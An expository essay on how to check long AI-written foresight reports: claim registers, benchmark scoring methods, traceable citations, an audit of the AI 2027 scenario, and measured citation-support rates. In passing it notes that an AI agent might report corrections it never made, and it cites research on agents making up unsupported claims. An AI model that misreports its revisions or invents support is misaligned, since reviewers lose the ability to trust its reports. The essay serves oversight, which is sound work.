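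Reviewers who receive only the finished text will waste much of their time finding out where its statements came from. They should also get a claim register, a table that does the same job as the GAO's index and lists each claim with its source, the supporting passage, its type and the result of any check so far. A non-specialist can go through the register before the specialists do and remove dead links and unsupported sentences. At the GAO the specialists go first, but they are reviewing the work of colleagues who gathered the evidence themselves. After the specialists comment, someone has to check any sentences that change.

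A list of the sources that the agent found but did not cite would also help specialists see what is missing. Copies of hard-to-obtain sources would help too, and the IPCC already supplies unpublished ones on request.

After the revision, reviewers should see the changed text beside the replies to their comments, because many of the glacier replies described revisions that were never made. An AI agent might also report a correction it did not make, or rewrite the surrounding sentences while making one. A reviewer should check any source added after the last review, because the WWF citation was added at that stage and went unnoticed.

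### Few specialists, many reports

The main objection to checking by specialists is that there are far too few of them. The IPCC normally gives its expert reviewers eight weeks, whereas the developer of *Deep Future* advertises a strategic analysis in 15 minutes. Someone who generates a report on rare earths one evening is unlikely to find even one mining analyst to read it, let alone 16 specialists in eight fields.

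Supporters of specialist review can reply that specialists need to see only the key claims. If each field had five, a specialist would check those five instead of 38 pages. The InterAcademy Council gave similar advice. Harold Shapiro, the economist who chaired its committee, told Scientific American that review editors should pick out the most important points.

The glacier error shows that reviewers can catch a mistake in one part of a report and miss it in another. As The Hindu reports, the draft summary for policymakers also included a claim that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the 2030s. India's government called this "a very drastic conclusion" and asked for a reference or a deletion. The authors deleted it, so a single comment kept the error out of the part that policymakers were most likely to read. But the government did not object to the stronger version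 in the main report, apparently because its reviewers had read only the 20-page summary.

Which claims are key depends on what the reader means to do with the report. The IPCC's broader conclusion about glaciers did not depend on the year 2035, so the date was not a key claim for the IPCC. But for an official planning reservoirs in northern India, it could have been the most important number in the volume. Someone who commissions a private report can more easily tell which claims are key, because they know what they are trying to decide.

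A newcomer still may not see which facts a conclusion rests on. Few people outside agronomy would think to ask how much water a tonne of wheat needs in the Gulf. It would be safer to show the specialist the conclusion first, ask what would have to be true for it to hold, and then compare the answer with the claims in the report. The specialist can then name a fact the report never mentions, which they could not do if someone else had chosen the claims to check.

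## The case for checking by software

A specialist who checks five key claims in each of eight fields checks only 40 statements in a report that may run to 4,500 sentences. Those 40 may be poorly chosen, and a false number among the unchecked sentences can still end up in somebody's budget. People who favour checking by software want every sentence checked, which only software can do before the reader needs the report.

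Software also checks page 280 as carefully as page 2. It can run again after every revision, so it would include sources that arrived after the last review, as the WWF report did in the IPCC's chapter on Asia. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI-written expert reports, reduced the cost of comparing claims with their sources to $0.95 per 1,000 claims. At three claims a sentence, checking the whole report would cost about $13.

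### From a paragraph to a score

Most of these systems follow the same steps, which are easiest to see in an example. This paragraph comes from an imaginary report on electric ferries, and Port Ellery is imaginary too:

> In March 2021 Port Ellery opened a charging berth for ferries, the first in the country [1]. It cost €14 million and serves nine boats. Diesel use in the harbour has since fallen by 60%. It was a bold step, and by 2035 most short ferry routes in Europe will be electric.

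The program first splits the text into claims. The opening sentence contains two, since the berth could have opened in March 2021 without being the first in the country. Next, it restores missing context. Nobody can look up "it cost €14 million", so the program rewrites this as "Port Ellery's first charging berth for ferries cost €14 million". It then drops what it can't check, in this case the opinion that the berth was a bold step and the forecast about 2035.

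Five claims remain. For each one the program searches for evidence, either in the cited source or on the open web, compares the claim with the evidence, and gives a verdict. Suppose it gets these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The berth opened in March 2021 | Source [1] gives the same month | Supported |
| It was the first in the country | Source [1] agrees | Supported |
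| It cost €14 million | Source [1] gives €41 million | Contradicted |
| It serves nine boats | Source [1] lists nine | Supported |
| Diesel use in the harbour has fallen by 60% since March 2021 | None, in source [1] or elsewhere | Unknown |

The last step is to add up the verdicts. Factual precision is the share of checked claims that the evidence supports:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{checked claims}} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%.$$

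Small choices in the earlier steps can change this number a lot. The paragraph scores 3 out of 4, or 75%, if the program leaves out claims with no evidence either way, but 2 out of 4, or 50%, if it keeps them and treats the opening sentence as a single claim. Scores from two systems are comparable only if both split and count claims in the same way.

Factual precision also gives every claim the same weight. The number of boats counts as much as the cost, even if the reader is an investor who will only use the cost. A writer can raise the score by adding easy facts, and can leave out an inconvenient study without lowering it. The score also excludes the forecast about 2035, which is presumably the reason the paragraph is in a foresight report.

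Researchers developed the method on much shorter texts. FActScore (2023) split AI-written biographies into small facts and compared each one with Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) rewrote each fact so that it made sense alone, then checked it with Google searches instead, so the method could handle subjects that Wikipedia covers badly. VeriScore (2024) extracted only verifiable claims, since ordinary prose is full of advice and opinion.

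### Claims with no footnote of their own

Writers rarely repeat a citation in every sentence, so a program that checks only sentences with footnotes will skip much of a report. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 37.5% of the claims that relied on a cited source had no citation of their own. Their system, DEER, deals with this by sorting claims into six types, based on whether a claim needs outside evidence and where that evidence is.

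| Type | Where the evidence is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | "Port Ellery opened a charging berth in March 2021 [1]." |
| B | A citation elsewhere in the same section | "It serves nine boats." |
| C | A citation in an earlier section | "Port Ellery's nine boats all share one berth." (two chapters later) |
| D | None needed: the sentence refers to the report's own contents | "Chapter 2 described the berth at Port Ellery." |
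| E | None needed: common knowledge, or the report's own reasoning | "Ferries carry passengers and vehicles." |
| F | Needed, but the report gives no source | "Rival ports plan to build 30 more berths." |

DEER checks types A, B and C. For each sentence $s_i$, a language model picks out the set $R(s_i)$ of earlier sentences on which its meaning depends, and $s_i$ inherits their citations. If $C(s)$ is the set of citations attached to a sentence $s$, the program opens the sources in

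$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k).$$

"It serves nine boats" has no citation of its own ($C(s_i)$ is empty), but it depends on the sentence before it, so the program opens that sentence's source, [1]. If the page behind an inherited citation doesn't support the claim, the program counts the claim as unsupported. Tracing citations this way raised the share of source-based claims that the program could check from 62.5% to about 91%. Opening every source cited nearby is simpler and finds up to 93% of the right citations, but it also brings in many irrelevant pages.

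The score depends heavily on how the program sorts the claims. If it classifies the diesel claim as relying on the opening sentence, the claim is type B, source [1] doesn't support it, and the paragraph scores 60%. If it classifies the claim as having no source, the claim is type F and isn't counted, and the paragraph scores 75%. A writer could therefore improve the score by leaving the weakest claims uncited. DEER separately measures the share of all claims that come with evidence, which would reveal this, so anyone using its results needs both numbers.

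The sorting is also still rough. The low-cost version that DEER uses, tested against human labels for 728 claims from two reports, got an F1 score of about 68 out of 100 on the six types and 79 on the easier question of whether a claim needs checking at all. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The software also failed to extract about 9% of the claims that the human annotators had marked, so it doesn't check everything.

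DEER's main measure, "Claim Factuality", tests only citation support, so a report that faithfully copied a wrong opening date from source [1] would pass.

### Searching beyond the report's own sources

To catch errors of that kind, a program has to look for evidence that the report did not cite. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this. It cuts a report into segments and extracts statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people. Then it searches the web for evidence on each one, whether or not the report gives a source. It labels a statement "right" if the evidence supports it, "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" if there isn't enough.

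They collected 900 reports between August and November 2025, 100 from each of nine commercial systems, and ran the agent on them. The table gives the averages per report for four of the systems, including the highest and lowest scorers.

| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 77% |
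| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 59% |

Gemini and DeepSeek have almost the same share of correct statements, but DeepSeek gets its score partly by making few statements. A Gemini report contains more than three times as many correct ones.

Unknown statements outnumber wrong ones for all nine systems. Some of the unknown statements are probably true, with their evidence behind a paywall or in a language the agent didn't search, and others may be invented, so a person still has to check them. The Gemini reports averaged about 52,000 characters, or perhaps 20 pages. A 300-page report with the same density would leave around 240 statements to look up, which is still far fewer than 4,500, provided the other verdicts are right. On 80 test statements, the agent's verdicts matched those of human experts 73% of the time.

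An open search can also confirm a falsehood if enough people have repeated it. In 2008, a checker searching for Himalayan glaciers could have found the *Down to Earth* article and marked the year 2035 as "right". A checking agent could have accepted EY's report on loyalty fraud as evidence, as three chatbots did. A program that counts matching pages will make this mistake more often than one that traces each page's number to its source.

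Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, went back to checking claims against the cited sources, but they separated two kinds of failure. The team, from the bank JPMorganChase, had AI agents write investment reports on large American companies. Its software then calculated three rates for each agent:

- the share of claims that the cited source supports,
- the share that nobody could verify, because the link was dead, too general, or led to a page that keeps changing,
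- the share with a false citation, where the program could read the source but the claim was not in it.

The team calls the last of these the hallucination rate, though it includes real sources that simply don't contain the claim.

Separating unusable links from unsupported claims changes how the agents compare. Among the claims that the program could compare with a source, Perplexity and Gemini both had support for about 80%. Perplexity's overall rate was higher, at 75.6% against 69.6%, because 13.1% of Gemini's claims had links that were no use for checking, against 5.9% of Perplexity's. An editor can often fix a bad link by finding a stable copy of the page, but a claim that isn't in its source needs rewriting or deleting. Grok had the most of these unsupported claims, at 34.1%, and OpenAI's agent had the fewest, at 11.2%.

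All four agents did worse on claims with numbers than on descriptive claims. For Perplexity, the sources supported 73.7% of the claims with numbers and 88.7% of the descriptive ones. Forecasts and scenarios usually start from numbers, so auditors of a foresight report should probably check those claims first.

### Scoring the report as a whole

A report can get every fact right and still be shallow, lopsided or hard to follow. Several teams have tried to assess these qualities with software too, and nearly all of them use a language model as the judge. However far such judges can be trusted, the scoring method also affects what their scores mean.

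Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, compare each report with a reference report on the same question. The AI judge decides how much four qualities matter for the task: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It writes detailed criteria for each, and scores both reports against them. If the new report's weighted total is $S_{\text{new}}$ and the reference's is $S_{\text{ref}}$, the final score is

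$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{new}} + S_{\text{ref}}}.$$

A report as good as its reference scores 50, and one that earns 6 points against the reference's 8 scores 43. Du and colleagues chose this design because judges who saw one report at a time gave almost everything high marks. The version of Gemini's research agent available in April 2025 wrote the references, so a high score means that a report compares well with Gemini's work, which may have had gaps. *AgentDisCo* (2026) uses the same method on new questions, with its own agent's reports as the references. It drops the separate citation check from DeepResearch Bench because many cited web pages disappear over time.

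A rubric removes the need for a reference. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, each with a weight $w_i$ between −5 and 5. Negative weights are for faults. The judge sets $m_i$ to 1 if the report meets a criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

Suppose the rubric for the ferry report has four criteria. The report earns all 5 points for comparing batteries with hydrogen, 1.5 of 3 points for dating only some of its forecasts, and both points for a clear layout. It loses 4 points for describing planned berths as if they already existed. The score is (5 + 1.5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 45%.

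In November 2025 the best agent, Gemini, scored 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. The leading systems score below 50% on DeepResearch Bench, where a score just under 50 means that a report is nearly as good as its reference. Sharma and colleagues misleadingly treat those scores as evidence of a similar weakness.

Between 45% and 50% of the agents' failures came from synthesizing sources poorly and missing the rubric's "implicit requirements", points that a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Newcomers to a subject will struggle to spot such gaps, so a rubric by someone who knows the subject can help them a great deal. The rubric writers had strong science or technical backgrounds and chose familiar areas, but they were not necessarily specialists in each subject.

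Rubrics also make it possible to use one specialist's knowledge to judge many reports, which partly answers the complaint that there are too few specialists. DEER gives its AI judges a subject expert's notes on what an adequate report must contain. These notes brought the judges' scores closer to those of human experts, which breaking the criteria into finer items had not done. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a larger collection, ResearchQA, which takes many of its criteria from experts' published survey articles and covers 21,400 questions in 75 fields.

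Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, tried asking the judge for a single mark out of ten and gave up, because the marks agreed with people's judgments less than 60% of the time. Once a judge had formed a good overall impression, it rarely went on to look for errors. They now use a different method for each quality:

- For coverage and presentation, the judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions.
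- For consistency, it has to find specific contradictions and errors, and the score depends on how many there are. The same method tests whether citations are attached to the right claims.
- For depth of analysis, it compares two reports side by side and picks the better one.
- For citation accuracy, it checks each claim against the page behind the link.

*DRACO* (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity, has about 39 criteria per task, roughly half of which concern factual accuracy. The rest cover breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citations. Perplexity's own agent came first with 70.5%. Scores are low partly by design. The company sampled difficult requests that had left its users dissatisfied, and whenever its agent scored above 90% on a draft rubric, it sent the rubric back to its author for revision.

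The best overall scores on five of these tests are below. Developers have since released stronger models than any of those in the table.

| Test | Date | Best score | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | June 2025 | 48.9, Gemini | 50 means level with the reference |
| ResearchRubrics | November 2025 | 67.7%, Gemini | Weighted share of criteria met |
| DeepResearchEval | January 2026 | 8.5 out of 10, Gemini | 5.3 with a different AI judge |
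| DRACO | February 2026 | 70.5%, Perplexity | 50.4% with a different AI judge |
| DEER | 2026 | 6.6 out of 10, GPT-5.2 with web search | Average of seven qualities, two of them about sources |

The rankings stayed fairly similar when the judge changed, so these tests are better for choosing between agents than for deciding whether a particular report is good enough.

How well a report is written is a poor guide to whether its facts are right. In *DRACO*, Perplexity's agent scored 90.3% for presentation but only 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citations. In *DREAM*, Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that fluent text with matching citations can hide faulty facts and reasoning, and they argue that an AI judge needs its own search tools to find them. Better sourcing doesn't guarantee better reasoning either. When Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 web search, its score for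 the integrity of its information rose from 2.3 to 6.9 out of 10, but its score for sound analysis fell from 5.7 to 5.1. They suspect that too much outside material can make the argument less clear.

Nearly all of this testing is on reports much shorter than 300 pages, and some of the methods don't scale well. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, measure repetition by having a judge compare paragraphs in pairs. A report with $k$ paragraphs has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so they limited the comparison to 30 pairs per report to save computation. A 300-page report with 1,500 paragraphs has more than 1.1 million pairs. Any program that checks for contradictions across a report has the same problem, unless it first identifies which paragraphs cover the same topic.

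### What a foresight report needs that the rubrics leave out

General rubrics cover some of what matters in foresight. DEER scores whether a report makes clear what it includes, what it leaves out and what it assumes, and the agents did particularly badly on this. Haque and colleagues come closest to a foresight rubric, because they score the quality of assumptions. In their scheme, a good report states each assumption next to the forecast that depends on it, justifies it with data, and tests it with a range or alternative scenarios. This is hard for people too. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), the professional analysts in their main comparison averaged 1.91 and Gemini averaged 2.00.

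Compared with the companies' later results, the analysts' forecasts had an average error of 17.1%, Grok's 17.5% and Perplexity's 27.6%. But the agents wrote their reports after the analysts had published theirs, sometimes when the results were already out, with instructions to use only information from before a cut-off date. Nearly all their citations respected that date, but citations can't show whether a model already knew the outcome.

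None of the general criteria in these tests measures how wide a range of futures a report considers. Caswell and Fang's scenarios would do well on this, since "Machines in the Middle" and "AI on a Leash" differ on whether society restrains the technology. An AI agent might instead write three scenarios for electric ferries that all assume cheap batteries and differ only in how fast the ports build berths. Such a report could score well on coverage, depth and readability and still leave a port authority unprepared for expensive batteries.

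Software could do part of this check. Suppose the report names two driving forces, the price of batteries and public subsidies for ports, and each could be high or low, which gives four combinations. A program can list what each scenario assumes about each force. If every scenario assumes cheap batteries, the list will show that the scenarios cover at most two of the four combinations. Some combinations may be too implausible to include, but the report should then explain why.

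A foresight rubric would need a few other criteria that a general one is likely to miss:

- Do the recommendations still make sense if a different scenario comes true?
- Does the report name early signs that would show which future is arriving?
- Would a paragraph from a scenario still be recognisable as fiction if someone copied it into another document?

A team could draw up a fuller list from good published reports. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) did this for finance. It sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types and identified the questions experts usually answer in each type. The same method might work for foresight, but the rubric would leave out whatever the source reports tended to overlook. If most of them never considered expensive batteries, the rubric wouldn't cover that possibility either. Someone who knows ferries would still have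 to check the list of driving forces for omissions.

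## The case for reports that readers can trace to their sources

Readers who rely on a publisher, a specialist or a program to check a report's facts have to trust the result. If the report showed where each statement came from, anyone could open the source, read the passage and decide whether it supports the statement. They could do this whether a person or an AI agent had written the report.

Traceable sources would suit private reports best, since nobody but their readers is likely to check them. Readers could also limit their checking to the claims that matter to their own decision. Specialists and software would benefit too, because they need the same sources to check a report. Chris Rudge could expose the invented book in Deloitte's Australian report only because the report cited it.

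*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls a research agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewer may use only the report, the cited sources and a record of how the two connect. An agent fails if the reviewer has to repeat the research or piece the reasoning together from activity logs. Taken literally, this standard would fail any agent that writes a report in 15 minutes, since nobody could check the report in much less time. It makes more sense to compare the effort of checking with the effort of redoing the research, as the paper's conclusion does.

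### What the report has to supply

A passage-level citation gives the source's exact words and their location, whereas an ordinary footnote names a document that may be 200 pages long. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature that adds passage-level citations to answers from Claude, the company's AI model. A developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences. Each cited claim in the answer then comes with the quoted sentences and their position, given as a page number for a PDF or a character range for plain text.

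Anthropic says the feature cites only supplied documents, which rules out made-up titles. But Claude still chooses which passage to attach and may choose a poor one. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, which is a gap for foresight because a forecast may appear only as a line on a chart.

Readers also need saved copies, because web pages change. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their three co-authors have since added several dated notes. In one from July 2025, they push their median forecast for a superhuman AI coder back by 1.5 years. In another from December, they explain that they replaced a graph because the original curve was wrong. A report that accurately described the first graph would now look wrong to anyone who followed the link. Few websites mark their changes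 this clearly, so the agent should save each page and note the date.

A record of the agent's searches and the pages it opened shows what it looked for and what it left out. It can also show where an error began. For *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared sentences in a report with the agent's plan, its subagents' research notes and a numbered list of the web addresses they had verified. If a note has the right figure and the report has the wrong one, the mistake happened during the writing. But the annotators judged only whether the report agreed with those records, so they would miss an error that the report copied from a note.

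A log of actions doesn't explain why a source supports a claim. Rasheed and colleagues describe a paper by The AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments and writes them up. The paper claimed to make AI training more efficient, although its experiment used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The logs showed what the agent had run, but evaluators spent hours working out how the agent had reached its conclusion.

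Finally, the report should label each statement as fact, inference, forecast or scenario. A claim register can hold these labels along with everything else. Here is an entry for a claim about Norland, an imaginary country:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, page 112 | "Norland's data centres will double their electricity use to 40 terawatt-hours (TWh) by 2035." |
| Type | Forecast, which assumes a present figure of 20 TWh |
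| Key claim? | Yes: the advice to build gas plants depends on it |
| Source | Norland Grid Company, *Demand Outlook 2025*, page 31 |
| Passage | "In the high-growth scenario, data centres use 40 TWh in 2035, up from 20 TWh in 2025." |
| Copy | Saved on 4 November 2026 |
| Original source? | Yes, the company ran the model |
| Other evidence | The same page gives 30 TWh in the central scenario; the energy ministry expects 28 |
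| Result | Too strong |
| Correction | "could double to 40 TWh by 2035 in the grid company's high-growth scenario; its central scenario gives 30" |

A bare footnote to the outlook would have looked fine, since the number is on the cited page. Readers can see the problem because the entry quotes the words before the number.

### Seven questions for each claim

An auditor can take each claim through the questions below. The examples are a mixture of real cases and inventions about Norland.

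| Question | Errors it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the source open? | Invented sources, dead links | The nonexistent book in Deloitte's Australian report |
| 2. Is it on the subject? | Real but irrelevant sources | A study of home heating, cited for data centres in Norland |
| 3. Does the passage say this? | Wrong numbers, names and dates | PwC's inflated count of charging points in China |
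| 4. Is it the original source? | Copying errors further back | The miscopied year in the IPCC's glacier forecast |
| 5. Is it current? | Evidence that someone has replaced or withdrawn | Norland's 2022 outlook, cited after the 2025 edition came out |
| 6. Do other sources disagree? | One-sided selection, and sources that are themselves wrong | The papers on growing Himalayan glaciers that the IPCC's chapter left out |
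| 7. Is the claim as strong as the passage? | Smoothing, and scenarios that have turned into forecasts | Norland's 40 TWh |

The quick questions come first, so the auditor wastes little time on a source that doesn't exist. If the answer to the first question is no, the auditor should still search briefly for the title, because a citation with wrong details may point to a real source that supports the claim, as some of KPMG's seemed to. The first three questions require only the cited source and some patience. The sixth is much harder for a newcomer, who may not know where to look for disagreement. A separate problem is that readers may not open the sources.

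Before starting, the auditor has to decide exactly which words the source is supposed to support. An audit of *AI 2027* shows that this is easy to get wrong.

### Auditing *AI 2027*

The human-written scenario *AI 2027* combines fiction with links to real papers, the same mixture that makes AI-written foresight reports hard to check. In the story, AI agents gradually take over research at an imaginary company, OpenBrain. Oscar Davies has posted a series on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares sentences in the scenario with the papers they link to. The first part, *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports*, starts with a sentence from a box about early 2027: "Self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes before."

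The link opens a paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which is on the right subject. In their method, an expert breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI answer those, and the expert combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer on its own, and the cycle repeats with the slightly better AI. They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program as the expert. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers.

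Davies is right that the source doesn't support the sentence as written. "Minor successes" is fair, but "general intelligence" is not, because Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The source would support a narrower claim, such as "A self-improvement method meant for complex problems had worked on small algorithmic ones."

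Davies's audit has faults too. It quotes Christiano and colleagues as leaving "a convincing demonstration to future work" and ends the sentence there with a full stop, but the original sentence goes on to promise reasons to think the method will probably work on complex real-world tasks. Davies also treats the paper as evidence for the forecast that AI models will become good at judging subjective things such as the quality of a piece of work, when AI 2027 links to it from a different sentence. A commenter pointed this out on LessWrong, another forum, where Davies had posted the article as *The AI 2027 report is not backed up by evidence*. Davies replied that the paper doesn't support the linked sentence either, which is a better argument than the one in the article.

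Removing the citation to the 2018 paper would probably change little in the scenario, because the scenario's forecast of a superhuman coder in 2027 relies mainly on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

The other disputed claim is about "research taste", the ability to decide what to study and which experiments to run. In the scenario, by January 2027 an AI called Agent-2 is as good at this as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a paper in a footnote, where they claim only that there is "some evidence that AI systems already have some basic research taste". In *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*, Davies argues that the paper doesn't support the claim about Agent-2. An auditor should check whether it supports the footnote's claim instead, since no paper could confirm the skill of an imaginary AI in 2027.

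In the paper, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote research ideas and reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. They judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. This is some evidence that AI can come up with ideas, but taste also involves choosing between them, and Davies quotes the paper's finding that AI models "cannot evaluate ideas reliably yet". The footnote's cautious wording is just about defensible, but it should have mentioned this finding. The footnote also cites a second paper, about an "AI co-scientist", which Davies promises to discuss but doesn't.

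The footnote's weaker point is that its evidence is no longer current. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) came out two months after *AI 2027*. In that study, 43 experts carried out AI and human ideas, spending over 100 hours on each, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't have known this in April 2025, but a report that repeats their footnote today should include it. The report should also include direct tests of how well AI models choose between ideas, such as Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, in which models pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs.

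Davies makes a similar mistake in *Mistakes in AI 2027 Part 2*. The scenario describes OpenBrain using "techniques that utilize AIs to train other AIs", after which its model learns to reason about its rules. The footnote gives two examples of such techniques, and Davies looks in a paper on one of them for proof that AI can reason, though the footnote didn't cite it as proof of that. In all three posts, Davies tests a source against a claim it was not cited to support. A claim register would have prevented most of the argument by putting each source beside the exact words it supports and labeling anything imaginary.

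Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors don't appear to have replied to Davies, although AI 2027's website offers $100 for every error that readers find. Davies says the team makes basic mistakes "in every relevant instance", but three posts of examples that Davies chose can't establish that. The posts do show the value of traceable sources, because outsiders could check the scenario against its sources and then check Davies's criticisms in the same way.

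### Paywalls, joint conclusions and AI-written sources

If a linked paper costs $40, readers can't check a claim against it without paying. The register helps by quoting the passage, but they still have to trust that the quotation is accurate and isn't retracted in the next paragraph. An agent can often find a free version on a researcher's own page. If it can't, the register should record that the source is behind a paywall and whether the agent read the whole paper or only the abstract. For a key claim, it is worth buying the paper or asking someone with library access.

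A more serious objection is that the most valuable conclusions in a foresight report combine several sources, so there may be no passage to quote. Suppose the Norland report concludes that the country will be 8 TWh short of electricity in 2035. That figure appears in none of the sources because it is the 20 TWh of extra demand from data centres minus the 12 TWh of supply from planned wind farms, assuming nothing else changes.

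Rasheed and colleagues propose that the agent record its reasoning as a separate step between the sources and the conclusion, and mark each source as supporting or contradicting what follows. The reader can then check the two numbers, the subtraction and the assumption. In the grid company's central scenario, demand grows by only 10 TWh and the shortage becomes a surplus of 2 TWh. The reader needs to know whether the argument works, so it doesn't matter much if the agent wrote down its reasoning after reaching the conclusion.

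They propose four measures of how well a report does this:

- coverage: the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources;
- soundness: the share of citations in which the source supports the claim;
- contradiction transparency: the share of conflicts between the sources that the report mentions;
- audit effort: the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Two of these measures could mislead. The soundness formula scores each source separately, and neither the demand outlook nor the wind plan implies a shortage of 8 TWh by itself. A valid conclusion could therefore score zero out of two, unless the auditor scores the two numbers as separate claims. Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent that never found the ministry's lower forecast would lose no points for leaving it out. A reader could at least see from the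 search record that the agent never looked for it.

The trail may also lead to a page that an AI wrote. Rasheed and colleagues warn that fabricated "junk science" already turns up in Google Scholar, where agents can find and cite it. The auditor can catch many such pages by asking the fourth question, which requires following the trail to somebody who measured, surveyed or modelled the thing in question. Davies complains that in writing about AI, references often never lead to such a source. When they don't, the auditor should mark the claim as unsupported in the register, however many pages repeat it.

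Where a page's numbers came from matters more than whether an AI wrote it. An AI-written summary of Norland's outlook is harmless if the auditor can open the outlook. An invented study with invented data is much more dangerous, because it looks like an original source and could pass the first five questions. Only the sixth is likely to expose it, and answering it may take a specialist who knows that nobody ran the study.

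## How often the reports are wrong, and in what way

Nobody seems to have measured the error rate of a 300-page AI-written foresight report. Researchers have tested shorter reports, mostly of a few thousand words, and their results look very inconsistent. DeepResearchEval checked reports against the open web and found evidence against only about 4% of Manus's statements. A PwC team studying citations found that the cited pages failed to support 61% of GPT-5 Mini's claims. The two studies tested different agents and also defined errors differently. DeepResearchEval tested whether statements were true, while the PwC team tested only whether the cited pages supported them.

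### Links that work and pages that don't support the claim

The PwC study, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 AI models as research agents on questions that need several sources. A program matched each citation with the sentences it belonged to and checked whether the link opened. An AI judge then decided whether the cited page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts. The table shows six of the models.

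| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right subject therefore learns very little about whether the page supports the claim.

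These figures probably make the reports look worse than they were. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't contain the fact, or if the judge was uncertain. The program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so an agent's own reasoning could fail because the next cited page didn't contain it. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but doesn't report how often people agreed with them. The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives 130, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 questions per model much better.

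*Who is the Agent to Blame?* gives a better estimate of how much is made up, by tracing unsupported sentences back through the agents' notes. In reports by AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed one. About 31% of the failures were hallucinations, meaning the material the agent was working from did not fully support the sentence. In the rest, the agent had the evidence, but the citation was missing, incomplete or attached to an uncited note. Multiplying the 41.3% failure rate by 31% suggests that roughly 13% of the sentences that needed a citation were at least partly made up. When a small model ran every part of another system, TrajectoryKit, citations supported only 7.1% of sentences, and 95% of the failures were hallucinations.

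Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, got a similar result for commercial agents. Between 10% and 15% of the claims in the agents' notes and reports had no support in anything the agents had retrieved. The team had deliberately picked hard questions, the ones on which two other agents hallucinated most.

Developers have since released stronger models than those PwC tested, but these won't necessarily produce better citations. In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

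### Longer searches and longer reports

A long foresight report takes a lot of searching, and more searching may make the citations less reliable. Onweller's team let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as running a search or opening a page, and measured how often the cited pages supported the claims.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
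| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

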